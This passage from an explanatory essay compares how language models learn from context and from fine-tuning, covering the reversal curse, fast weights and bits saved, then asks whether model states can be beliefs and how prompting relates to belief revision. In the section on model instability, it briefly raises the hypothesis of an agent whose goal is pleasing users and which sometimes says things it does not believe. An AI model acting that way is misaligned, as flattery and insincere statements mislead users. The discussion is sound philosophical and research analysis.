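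But none of the runs removed or cleared the recurrent state to see whether the gradient steps would then help more. Saka compared finished models from different releases, which probably differ in their training as well as in their attention, and measured the loss of only two hybrids. At the step size that suited Qwen3-4B, the changeable weights of Qwen3.5-4B moved five times as far and its predictions got worse, so the method may simply suit that model less well. (This can't be the whole story, since the weights of the larger hybrid moved about as far as those of the softmax models and it still gained less than 1%.)

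The two kinds of gradient step also reduce different errors. The delta rule improves recall of a value within one layer, while Saka's updates improve prediction of the next token. Saka cites Liu and colleagues for the equivalence, but their theorem covers only the first kind of step. In models with 760 million weights, Tandon and colleagues found that adding a memory trained on recall lowered the loss by 0.009, and that training it on next-token prediction instead lowered it by a further 0.013. If improving recall improved next-token prediction equally well, the second change should have made little difference.

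Timing is also a problem. Saka recalculated the 2,048-token window from scratch for every chunk. If this included the recurrent state, as the description suggests, the state held nothing from before the window, while the gradient steps accumulated from the first page. The state could have adapted only to the last few pages, which the softmax models could also see. Perhaps a fast-weight memory can pick up an author's style from a few pages and softmax attention can't, but the experiment doesn't show this. A better test would compare two models trained on the same data that differ only in their attention, or clear a hybrid's recurrent state at intervals and check whether the gradient steps then gain several per cent.

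## How learning from context and from fine-tuning generalise differently

A language model can learn a fact from its context or from fine-tuning, and the difference affects which questions it can answer afterwards. The best-known example is the *reversal curse*, named by Berglund and colleagues. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone, but fails when asked who Mary Stone's husband is. A model with the same sentence in its context can usually answer.

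The reversal curse concerns only reversals that logically follow, such as the step from "wife" to "husband". It is often described as a failure to get from "A is B" to "B is A", which can mislead, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, because swapping the two ends of a sentence doesn't always give a valid conclusion. For example, "robins are birds" doesn't imply that birds are robins.

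### The same facts by two routes

A fair comparison has to give a model the same new information in context and through fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, did this with invented facts and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of short documents or put the documents in its context. For most datasets the context held all the documents, but for the largest, which repeated many of its facts, it held one in eight. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to several possible answers.

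| Facts | What the test required | After fine-tuning | With the facts in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities | Finding the name that fits a description | Near zero | Nearly perfect |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Concluding that glon are less dangerous than femp | Worse than in context | Somewhat better |
| 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Concluding that all troff are yomp | Above chance | Much better |
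| A hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense names | Reversals, syllogisms and inferences about held-out categories | Above chance on reversals | Moderately better overall |

For some of the celebrities, the training data always put the name before the description. The test gave a description of one of them and four possible names, so random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model scored near zero. Lampinen and colleagues found that it always chose names that had followed a description in training, whatever the question was. Its score was so low because it couldn't use the fact in reverse and had also become biased against names it hadn't been trained to predict.

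Fine-tuning did better on syllogisms, perhaps because word association is sometimes enough to solve them. After "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", the sentence "All X include Z" is a likely continuation even for a model that doesn't reason. Replacing "all" with "some" keeps the association but makes the inference invalid.

For the hierarchy, which was closer to real knowledge, Lampinen and colleagues took facts about actual animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles. Here fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, but the model may have used other facts instead of reversing anything. A model that has to get from "birds include eagles" to "eagles are a type of bird" may also have read that eagles have wings, which points to the same answer. For some categories, the articles stated only the larger category they belonged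 to, and the model had to infer the rest. Learning from context was hardly any better than fine-tuning at this.

Nonsense words probably make the advantage of context look smaller than it is. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model became considerably less accurate when given the facts in context. The advantage also depends on the model. A smaller Gemini with eight billion weights did worse on syllogisms with the facts in context than after fine-tuning. All these results come from one family of models released in 2024.

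The gap shrank or disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues had a language model read the training documents in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, then added this text to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger set was nearly perfect on the celebrities and often did better than in-context learning on the hierarchy. The added text only spelled out what the documents already implied. But a model trained on the reversed sentence can answer by recalling it, and may still be unable to reverse a fact by itself.

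### A memory with one way in

Next-token training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" teaches the model to predict Mary Stone from Tom Smith, but not Tom Smith from Mary Stone. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested whether this explains the reversal curse. The models saw most facts in both directions, so they could learn that the relations were reversible, but saw the test facts in only one. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to zero on the reversed test facts.

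They also tried two kinds of training that do require such predictions. A *masked language model* fills in words hidden anywhere in a sentence, using the text on both sides. The other method keeps next-token prediction but puts a copy of the sentence with gaps before the complete sentence, so the model has to work out what belongs in the gaps.

| Test facts | Masked language model | Next-token training with gapped copies | Either method, if it never hides the first name |
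|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first two columns don't cleanly compare the methods, because the last two rows used different pretrained models. The last column is the important one. Both methods worked only if training sometimes hid the first name, so that the model had to predict it from the rest. Weights can therefore support both directions, and the failure comes from the prediction task in ordinary training. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from models trained on facts in both orders. Their accuracy was nearly the same in each direction, and the failures after one-way training didn't come from a poor grasp of inverse relations.

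Coda-Forno and colleagues doubt that the successful models had a single representation of each fact. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't tell the shift between them from the shift between some unrelated pairs of facts. This suggests that the models stored the two separately, although the researchers acknowledge that the classifier would miss a nonlinear connection. The form of a question can matter as well as its direction. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that changing an internal "context state" during fine-tuning changes how a model can later retrieve the fact.

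### Reasoning over what the weights hold

A model that can recall a fact from its weights in only one direction could write the fact down first and then reason from the text. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this. They fine-tuned it on new facts, showed it a few examples of useful reasoning from a more capable model, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

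On syllogisms, the reasoning model did about as well as a model with all the facts in its context. The skill also carried over to a second set of facts not used in the reinforcement learning. Adding inferences to the first set's training data did not improve results on the second set compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which supports the suspicion that the added inferences mostly give the model sentences to recall.

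Strict reversals, where no chain of other facts leads to the answer, remained hard. Chaudhry and colleagues removed the bias that had affected the earlier test by also training the model to produce each celebrity's name with no description. Ordinary fine-tuning still failed, even when the model had 16 attempts at each question. Reasoning clearly improved the results, but learning from context still worked much better.

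One example shows how the reasoning model sometimes succeeded. Asked who had swum with the mythical Kraken, the model recalled one celebrity after another, each with a description (an architect, a hoverboard racer, a novelist), and rejected those that didn't fit. It used the stored facts in the direction it had learned them, from name to description, much as someone with only a phone number could find its owner by reading through the phone book. This dataset had 120 names. With millions, the model would have to recall the right one early. It also made mistakes when checking the names it recalled.

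### When the training text makes learning unnecessary

The text around a fact during fine-tuning can also affect how much the weights learn from that fact. A gradient step is larger when the prediction is worse. The slope of the loss with respect to the right token's score before the softmax is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If p is 0.1, the slope is −0.9, but if earlier text has already raised p to 0.9, the slope is only −0.1. Lampinen and colleagues suspect this is why splitting their augmented documents into separate sentences helped. When a document repeats a fact, the first statement makes the later ones easy to predict.

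*Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) tested the idea on a larger scale by fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all were about the right subject. Models trained with more documents about the right subject did better when documents at test time supported the correct answer, but worse when there were no documents or when the documents supported a wrong answer.

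The researchers interpret this as a shift from learning in the weights to learning from context. The result shows that the model relied more on context, but it doesn't show as clearly that the weights stored less. The test questions weren't in the fine-tuning data, so a model that could answer them without documents probably knew most of the answers before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have taught it to look for answers in the documents instead of its weights. However, updating only the feed-forward layers preserved more of the accuracy without documents than updating only attention did, which supports the researchers' view.

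Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained language models from scratch on books, varying only the length of the context window. Scores on questions without supporting text rose as the window grew to about 2,000 tokens, then fell. The fall may be partly due to the tests, because their questions are short and models trained on long windows are less adapted to short texts. The largest model had 750 million weights.

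Worked examples in the context can have a similar effect, but not for every task. When very small models were trained on rules for manipulating bits or strings, putting more examples in each training context made the models follow the examples even when they showed a wrong rule. This hardly happened with arithmetic or a simple cipher. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports a related effect in larger models trained on translation and database queries with labelled examples in context. When the training examples closely resembled the item to be answered, the models copied labels more often and did worse on items with no close match. When the training examples were random, the models later gained little from relevant ones. Training with both similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems.

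### Bits stored and bits used

In their unreviewed preprint of October 2026, Chlon and Huang propose a common measure for the two routes. A model that gives the right answer a probability of p needs −log₂ p bits to encode it, so learning is worth the number of bits it saves on new questions. On average, this saving divides into three parts:

$$\text{bits saved} = \text{bits stored} + \text{prior repair} - \text{decoding loss}$$

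The first part is the information about the answer in the context or the new weights. *Prior repair* is the benefit of learning which answers are likely before considering the particular case. *Decoding loss* is the available information that the model fails to use.

Suppose that a description fits one of four celebrities, each equally likely. Before learning anything, the model gives each of the four a probability of 1/8 and spreads the remaining half over other names, so the right name costs 3 bits. Learning that the answer is one of these four saves 1 bit, and learning which one saves another 2. Now suppose that a model with the facts in its context gives the right name a probability of 1/2, while a model fine-tuned on the facts in the other direction gives each of the four names 1/4:

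| | Bits stored | Prior repair | Decoding loss | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in context | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned on the facts | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The fine-tuned model stores 2 bits, since anyone could work out the answer by asking it to describe each of the four celebrities. By this measure, the reversal curse is a failure to use information in the weights. This agrees with the Kraken example and with Chlon and Huang's argument that precise fine-tuning usually stores everything that a short context contains, so any difference between fine-tuning and learning from context lies in decoding.

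The division has limited explanatory power. Its proof adds and subtracts the same logarithms, so the division holds for any model, including one that learns badly. Information also counts as stored even if no practical method could extract it. We can use the division to decide where to look for the cause of the reversal curse, but not to identify that cause.

GPT-2, released in 2019, is the only language model in which Chlon and Huang compared context with fine-tuning, and fine-tuning did better in one of their tests. When both methods used four passages of Shakespeare, the fine-tuned model's loss on new passages was 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token lower. They attribute this to fine-tuning repairing the model's prior, which context didn't do. Saka's gradient steps similarly improved predictions of a book's text without helping the model find details in it. Context therefore doesn't always generalise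 better, and may have less of an advantage when the task is to adapt to a general style.

### What different generalisation implies about the mechanism

The new questions a model can answer depend on whether it was prompted with a text or fine-tuned on it in the ordinary way, so prompting and ordinary fine-tuning are not the same. This is better evidence than the low overlap in predictions that Shen and colleagues measured, because their fine-tuned models often disagreed with one another too. The conclusion applies to ordinary fine-tuning, not to every possible change of weights. Saka's model scored at chance level after training on a sentence that stated a rule, but after distillation it did nearly as well as it did with a prompt.

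One might go further and infer that a forward pass doesn't perform gradient descent, since gradient descent on the same facts generalises differently. But gradient descent doesn't generalise in any particular way until we specify the parameters it changes. Take two tiny models that learn who is married to whom. The first has a separate weight for each question and answer, so "Ann's spouse is Bob" and "Bob's spouse is Ann" have different weights. The second has one weight for each person and multiplies the two to get a score for the couple. In both, every score starts at 0.25, and training on Ann's spouse takes one gradient step towards a score of 1, with a step size of 0.4 and half the squared error as the loss:

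| | Score for "Ann's spouse is Bob" | Score for "Bob's spouse is Ann" |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Separate weight for each direction | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| One weight for each person | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Both models used gradient descent on the same fact with the same loss, but only the first has a reversal curse. Chlon and Huang give a general measure of this effect, the number of bits saved on a new question for each bit saved on the training data. At the start of training it equals

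$$r = \frac{g_{\text{question}} \cdot g_{\text{data}}}{g_{\text{data}} \cdot g_{\text{data}}}$$

where each g is a gradient with respect to the model's weights. They mention a fact and its reversal as an example in which the gradients are perpendicular and r is 0. The first tiny model fits that description, whereas in the second r is 1.

Wang and Sun found a similar contrast in transformers. They gave each person or thing a single trainable vector in place of a name, trained the networks on many facts in both directions, and tested them on the reverse of other facts. With ordinary training, the networks then learned reversal well. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. These figures are slightly generous because they are the best scores on the test facts during training. The networks were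 never trained to give the first item of a test fact from the second, so Coda-Forno and colleagues' condition doesn't hold for every network.

The difficulty returns when the network has to read names made of tokens. Wang and Sun conjecture that one reason is interference between people with similar names. Suppose the network builds the representations a and b of two people from hidden units with activities α and β. A gradient step of size η on the shared weights then changes the first representation by

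$$\Delta a = -\eta\left(|\alpha|^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} + (\alpha\cdot\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\right)$$

If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), then |α|² is 2 and α·β is 1, so an error about the second person has half as much effect on what the network represents about the first person as an equal error about the first person. Some researchers think that networks represent the same person differently when reading the name and when predicting it.

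Regression transformers give a more direct answer to the inference, because there is much better evidence that they fit an inner model than that language models do. Chlon and Huang trained one with 104,194 weights on linear functions of eight inputs. When the examples fitted in its context, every fine-tuning schedule they tried made its predictions worse than leaving the weights alone, although the same network learned well from the examples in a forward pass. An inner linear model has only eight weights to fit, so a few examples can determine most of them. The difference can vanish if gradient descent acts on the linear model itself rather than on the transformer's weights, since the best single layer of linear attention performs exactly one such step.

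The reversal results do tell us something about what an inner model in a language model would have to be like, if there is one. A fast-weight memory can have a reversal curse of its own. If Ann is the vector (1, 0) and Bob is (0, 1), storing Bob under the key Ann gives a matrix that returns Bob for Ann but only zeros for Bob. To answer both questions, the network must also store Ann under the key Bob:

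$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both names are in the context by the end of the sentence, so suitable weights could store an entry under each name. Softmax attention keeps the whole sentence and can instead look it up by either name. The near-perfect score on the celebrities is therefore evidence against an inner memory that can be looked up by only one of the names, but not against gradient descent.

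Pretraining may also explain why language models are good at reversing facts in context. Text often states a fact and later refers back to it in the reverse order, so training on text prediction favours weights that can use a sentence in both directions. Engineers choose the update rule for ordinary fine-tuning, and pretraining doesn't prepare the weights for it. Tandon and colleagues did train their models' starting weights so that later gradient steps would help. If those models could reverse isolated facts learned through such steps, that would be good evidence that much of the gap comes from this lack of preparation.

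## Which states of a language model could be beliefs

If a language model has beliefs, prompting and fine-tuning may be two ways of changing them, depending on which of its states could be beliefs. The weights seem the obvious candidate, since they hold most of a model's knowledge. According to one argument, though, nothing in the weights can be a belief, because they no longer change after training.

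### Beliefs that cannot change

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses an argument that language models have no beliefs. It starts from two premises of the philosopher Grace Helton. You have a belief only if you are obliged to change it when you meet strong evidence against it, and you are obliged to do something only if you are able to do it. So you can't believe anything that you are unable to stop believing. According to the argument, a trained model can't change its mind because its weights are frozen, so it has no beliefs.

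The last step assumes that a model could change its beliefs only by changing its weights. Goldstein and Levinstein reject this because models learn in context. For example, if a prompt gives the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi, a model may do better when asked for Marie Curie's. What the model learns this way doesn't last beyond the session, but people also forget things they have learned.

Their example isn't ideal, because the two nationalities may only show the model what kind of answer to give, and Helton's premises concern evidence *against* a belief. Suppose a model learned in training that a company's head office is in Leeds. A user pastes in a recent notice that the office has moved to York and asks for the address, and the model answers York. The model has changed its answer in response to counter-evidence, but its weights haven't changed.

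Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a model's standing (dispositional) representations would be in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations. Only the activations respond to evidence, so Helton's argument could allow a model occurrent beliefs but no standing ones. The weights would hold unchanging representations that guide what the model does without being beliefs.

If so, a model's beliefs would be unlike a person's. In a person, an occurrent belief and a standing belief are usually the same belief, active at some times and not at others. Someone who reads about the move at breakfast still believes at lunch that the office has moved, even after hours of thinking about other things. In the model, York would be in the activations while Leeds remained in the weights, and the model would answer Leeds again in the next conversation. This also differs somewhat from forgetting,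 because a person who forgets the move may be unsure where the office is, whereas the model reliably goes back to its old answer.

The difficulty comes partly from thinking of the weights as containing the answer "Leeds", when they determine an answer only together with a context. The model answers Leeds after some contexts and York after others, so the disposition to accept a credible notice is in the weights just as much as the disposition to answer Leeds. The model's dispositions at any moment depend on both the weights and the context, and its standing beliefs could too.

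### A fact that goes unused for sixty turns

Early in a long conversation, a user mentions that her sister is allergic to peanuts. The next sixty turns are about a tax return. Then the user asks for a recipe for her sister's birthday cake, and the model gives one without peanuts. How should we describe the status of the information about the allergy during the tax discussion?

The information about the peanut allergy isn't in the weights, so on Goldstein and Levinstein's mapping it can't be a standing belief. It doesn't seem to be an occurrent belief either, since it has no noticeable effect on the tax advice. The key-value cache may hold activations for the word "peanuts", but if every stored activation were an occurrent belief, a model with a hundred pages in its context would be thinking of all of them at once. Software can also delete the cache between turns and recalculate it later.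 While the user looks for a receipt, no forward pass is running, and the information may exist only as a line of text in a file.

We could say that a fact is occurrent when the model attends to it. This gives no sharp boundary, because the softmax never makes a token's share of attention exactly zero. Even if "peanuts" scores 10 lower than each of 1,000 other tokens, it gets a share of about 1 in 22 million. The same token can also get a large share in one attention head and a tiny one in another. Perhaps being occurrent is a matter of degree, as it seems to be when people have something at the back of their minds. But a large share of attention doesn't guarantee a large effect on the output, so attention would be a poor measure of how occurrent a fact is.

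The model's information about the allergy is much more like a standing belief. It stays available while the conversation is about something else and affects the answer when it becomes relevant. It can also change in response to evidence. If the user writes on turn 40 that the allergy is to walnuts, not peanuts, the model can choose recipes based on the correction. A model can therefore have revisable states that function as standing beliefs, although they last only until the conversation ends or the text they depend on drops out of the context window.

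### Otto's notebook

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers used a thought experiment to argue that text could hold a standing belief. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to see an exhibition, he looks up the museum's address in the notebook and goes there. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, just as someone with a good memory believes it before recalling it. They think the notebook can hold his beliefs because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds in it.

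A transcript is even easier to consult than a notebook. As long as it fits in the context window, all of it is available in every forward pass, and the model doesn't have to do anything to retrieve it. This weakens a common objection to the case of Otto, that he believes only that the address is *in his notebook* and learns the address itself by reading. The objection is more convincing for a model that keeps notes in a separate file, because that model can't use a fact until it issues a search command and the text enters its context.

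Trust is harder to establish. Otto writes down what he accepts, but anyone can put text into a model's context. A user might paste in a novel about a world where nobody has allergies, or a swindler's email with a request to explain the trick. The sentences in such texts are as available to the model as the one about peanuts, yet a good model won't rely on them when it answers questions about the real world. So a sentence in the context can count as a belief only if the model treats it as true.

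### Where the fact is stored and what the model does with it

A *dispositionalist* thinks that belief consists mostly of treating something as true. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to have a certain pattern of dispositions to act, reason and feel. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will go there for a beer, conclude that there is beer in the kitchen, and feel surprised if the fridge is empty.

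Language models may feel nothing, so Schwitzgebel leaves out the dispositions to have experiences and marks what remains with an asterisk. A model believes* something if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it in related answers, rarely denies it and draws the obvious conclusions from it. GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, kept to Paris as the capital of France when he suggested Nice, and used the fact to recommend other cities to a tourist. It was too unsteady about which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table to believe* any answer. (It is cobalt.)

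On this account, the allergy can be a belief* whether the model stores it in weights, tokens or a cache. The two complaint sorters would also have the same beliefs*, because they behave identically in every conversation. How a model learned a fact still matters indirectly, by affecting what the model can do with it. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model that can repeat a fact may be unable to reverse or apply it, and so has only part of the pattern. It usually has more of the pattern when the same text is in its context. A dispositionalist could therefore find fuller beliefs in the context than in the weights.

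*Representationalists* such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor disagree that the pattern is enough. They think that a believer must also have an internal state that represents the fact and helps to produce the behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for such a state in a language model. Each comes in degrees, and each has turned out to be hard to meet or to test:

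| Condition | What it requires | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state usually matches the truth where the model should know it | Probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts fell to 40–60% on sets that included sentences with "not" |
| Coherence | It respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases the sentence | Other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, can pass the same tests |
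| Uniformity | The same code marks truth in every subject | Positive and negative statements about cities seemed to have different codes |
| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to write | Nobody knows the model's overall method well enough for a general test |

The condition of use distinguishes such a state from a mere record. A dictionary, for example, contains accurate information but doesn't use it. To test whether a language model uses a representation, researchers can change the activations that seem to mark a sentence as true and see whether the output changes as it should. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine doing this with "umbrellas help keep people dry". If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, it was probably using the representation.

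They chose to look inside models partly because the models of the time offered little behaviour to interpret and did no long-term planning. This reason is weaker now. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide a task into parts, test their work and change their plans when something fails. The agent's beliefs about the code are a natural explanation for this behaviour. But evidence from behaviour can conflict with evidence from inside the model, as the case of the unused allergy shows.

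While the model is working on the tax return, a dispositionalist can say that it believes* in the allergy, because it would leave out peanuts if asked for a recipe. A probe that looks for a mark of truth may find nothing until a sentence about the allergy passes through the network. A representationalist could reply that the cached keys and values for the original sentence are the stored representation. Researchers could test this by changing those keys and values and then asking for the recipe. If software has deleted the cache, only the text is left, and a representationalist has to decide whether a sentence that the network must first interpret can be one of the model's representations.

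Facts in the weights raise a similar problem. A model might store the sentence "Paris is in France" in some form, or it might only work out the answer when someone asks. People often do the second. For example, most people have never considered whether penguins live in the Sahara, but they would say no at once. Philosophers call this a *tacit* belief, and some representationalists hold that it isn't stored at all. Some of what a model knows from training may be tacit in this sense. The model would then derive it from the weights, but the weights wouldn't store it as a standing belief.

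### Whether the training had the right purpose

Even a representation that meets all four conditions might not be a belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, while imagining something false is not a mistake. To be a belief, a state must have truth as its standard of correctness. For a model trained only to predict text, the standard is how well it predicts. If an inaccurate but simple picture of the world improved the model's predictions, it would meet that standard. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models generally have no beliefs, even if they represent the world.

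Further training can change this. People who rate a model's answers often reward truthful ones, and truth can then become part of the purpose of the model's states. A camera could have the same effect by making the model's states respond to what the camera records. So could training text selected for being true. Hofweber and colleagues admit that the details are unclear, since raters can only reward what they *think* is true.

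On one view, a model can have beliefs only if its training text is true by design and not by luck. Suppose two laboratories train identical models on the same files in the same order, but only one chose the files for their truth. The models end up with the same weights and give the same answers in every conversation, yet on this view only one of them could have beliefs. A dispositionalist would reject this conclusion. Someone who thinks a state's function depends on its history could accept it, and could compare the other model to a stone shaped by a river, which isn't a tool even if it is identical to a hand axe.

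Herrmann and Levinstein's answer to a related sceptical argument also applies here. Evolution selected human brains for reproductive success rather than accuracy, but people still have beliefs, because tracking the truth was useful. Predicting text could similarly lead a model to track the truth. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that tracking the truth because it is useful differs from having truth as a standard, but they would then need to explain how human beliefs acquired that standard from evolution.

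The AI researcher Murray Shanahan is sceptical for another reason. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he allows people to speak loosely of a chatbot's beliefs but warns against taking this literally. He argues that we normally use the word "belief" to explain the behaviour of embodied creatures, which changes with what they find out about their surroundings. A simple chatbot can't check, for example, whether a pot is full of water. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he describes simple chatbots as role-playing someone who has beliefs.

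Shanahan thinks less caution is needed as models gain the ability to see images, fetch web pages and run code. Many current models can do all of this, so his scepticism applies to them less than it did to the chatbots of 2022. If belief requires responding to what one finds out, as it does in his test, the best candidates are states that depend on the context. When a coding agent runs a program and gets an error message, the message enters its context, but its weights stay the same.

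### The model or the conversation

Those states differ between conversations, so it is unclear who the believer is. Suppose one user pastes in the notice about York while another pastes in a forged notice that gives the new address as Hull. The same weights serve both conversations, so if the believer were the shared model, it would believe simultaneously that the head office is in York and that it is in Hull. It seems better to say that each conversation has its own belief.

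Hofweber and colleagues' definition of *credence*, or strength of belief, makes the same point with numbers. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and compare the probability of all the ways of agreeing with that of all the ways of disagreeing:

$$\text{credence in } p = \frac{P(\text{agree})}{P(\text{agree}) + P(\text{disagree})}$$

Answers that do neither, such as a refusal, drop out. Suppose that p is "the head office is in Leeds", and that a model agrees with probability 0.6 and disagrees with probability 0.2. Its credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If the notice about York comes before the question, the probabilities might be 0.04 and 0.76, and the credence falls to 0.05. These two credences come from one set of weights, so a number for "the model's" credence means little unless we also give the context. (The method assumes that the model answers honestly, and Hofweber and colleagues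 say that it wouldn't work for a model able to lie.)

In his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers also holds that users interact with a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a conversation, not with an abstract model or a piece of hardware, according to the Simons Foundation's abstract. He credits this entity only with *quasi-beliefs*, which a system has if we can interpret its behaviour as a believer's, whether or not it has beliefs in any deeper sense.

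Different machines may produce successive replies in one conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains that Chalmers compares this to an Amazon shopping cart, which is real even though computers around the world may implement it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch regards a lasting conversation partner as an illusion, because each reply is a separate piece of processing. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out phenomenology, or what experience is like. Both objections matter more for whether anyone is there to talk to than for where a quasi-belief could last, since the transcript carries the allergy from one machine to the next, much as a cart keeps its contents.

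Choosing the conversation also helps with the objection that models are unstable, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious. A small change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to attribute lasting beliefs and goals to the model. They suggest that each session might be a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Alternatively, a single agent with the stable goal of pleasing users might be behind all the sessions, sometimes saying things it doesn't believe.

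Even a single conversation may contain more than one candidate for a belief. If a user asks for a dialogue between an astronomer and someone who thinks the earth is flat, the model writes both parts. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes models as representing the beliefs of the people whose writing they imitate. It defines a "belief" as a part of the model's state that carries a lot of information about what such a person has observed. By that definition, a belief in a flat earth could be present in the conversation without belonging to the conversation as a whole. To find out whether it does, we would have to see what the model treats as true after the dialogue ends.

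The force of the revisability argument depends on what we take the believer to be. If it is the conversation, it begins with dispositions from the weights, somewhat as a person begins adult life with dispositions from their upbringing, and it can revise them in response to evidence until it ends. After the notice, the answer stays York for the rest of the conversation, so the conversation has a revised standing belief. The Leeds answer the next morning comes from a different believer, because it is given in a new conversation that does not contain the notice.

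If a company fine-tunes its model on the notice overnight, conversations that have already ended don't change, and new ones have a different starting point. But suppose a user returns to an unfinished conversation after the company has replaced the weights. The answer was Leeds yesterday and is York today, although nothing in the transcript mentions a move.

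## Whether prompting and fine-tuning are different kinds of belief change

People often say that a prompt gives a language model evidence, while fine-tuning changes the prior beliefs that it brings to the evidence. If this is right, the two differ in kind, even when they lead to the same answer. But a change of weights can reproduce the effect of a prompt, which suggests that they may be the same thing under two descriptions. To decide between these views, we first need to know what kinds of belief change there are. (The question assumes that models have beliefs, at least in the sense of stable dispositions to treat things as true.)

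### Four ways to change a belief

Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.1 to the company's head office having moved from Leeds to York, and 0.9 to it still being in Leeds. They then read a notice of the move. They think such a notice would appear with probability 0.9 if the office had moved, and 0.01 if it hadn't.

*Conditioning* means adopting the probabilities that one's old beliefs already gave on the supposition that the evidence is true:

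$$P(\text{York} \mid \text{notice}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.01} = 0.91$$

The old beliefs fix the result completely, and they also fix how the person should respond to any later evidence.

*Replacing the prior* means swapping the old probabilities for new ones that don't follow from them. A person could go straight to 0.91 for York without reading anything. They could also change how strongly they treat a notice as evidence. If they came to think that false notices appear with probability 0.3, the same notice would raise their probability for York from 0.1 to only 0.25. A prior in this sense includes a person's standards of evidence as well as their opinions.

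*Supposing* means reasoning from a claim without accepting it. Someone who supposes that the office is in York will look up trains to York, but will still pay only 10p for a bet that returns £1 if the office is there. Supposing something false is not a mistake, and neither is imagining it, which Hofweber and colleagues contrast with believing it. Supposing can involve the same calculation as conditioning, but the person doesn't adopt the result.

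*Belief revision* in the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, deals with beliefs that one either has or lacks. A person's beliefs form a set K that contains everything that follows from them. To revise K by a new claim p, one first removes enough to make room for p and then adds it, along with its consequences:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

Suppose someone believes that a company's head office is in Leeds and that the company has only one head office. If they learn that there is a head office in York, they must drop at least one of these beliefs to stay consistent, but logic doesn't determine which. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) note in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that the AGM theory of belief revision tells people to give up the beliefs that explain and inform least, but philosophers don't agree on a single theory of which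 beliefs these are.

### A prompt as evidence

In one sense, prompting is always conditioning. Multiplying a model's next-token probabilities gives a probability for any whole text, so that

$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{context}) = \frac{P(\text{context, then next token})}{P(\text{context})}$$

The weights determine all these probabilities and so act as the prior. But the equation is true of every language model, including one with random weights. It describes only which tokens follow which, so it doesn't show that the model treats the claims in a text as evidence about the world. A model could continue the notice perfectly in the company's style and still have no consistent belief about where the office is.

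A sensible change of answer doesn't show this either. Going from 0.1 to 0.91 multiplies the odds on York by about 90. We can call any such change conditioning if we choose the strength of the evidence afterwards, in this case by deciding that the evidence was about 90 times as likely if the office had moved as if it hadn't. The machine-learning researcher Bryan Wilder makes the general point that one can rationalise any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences to the agent. The same problem arose with weight patches, which look like gradient descent if we can choose a new loss at every step. For the claim of conditioning to be informative, we have to decide how much the evidence should count before we look at the answer.

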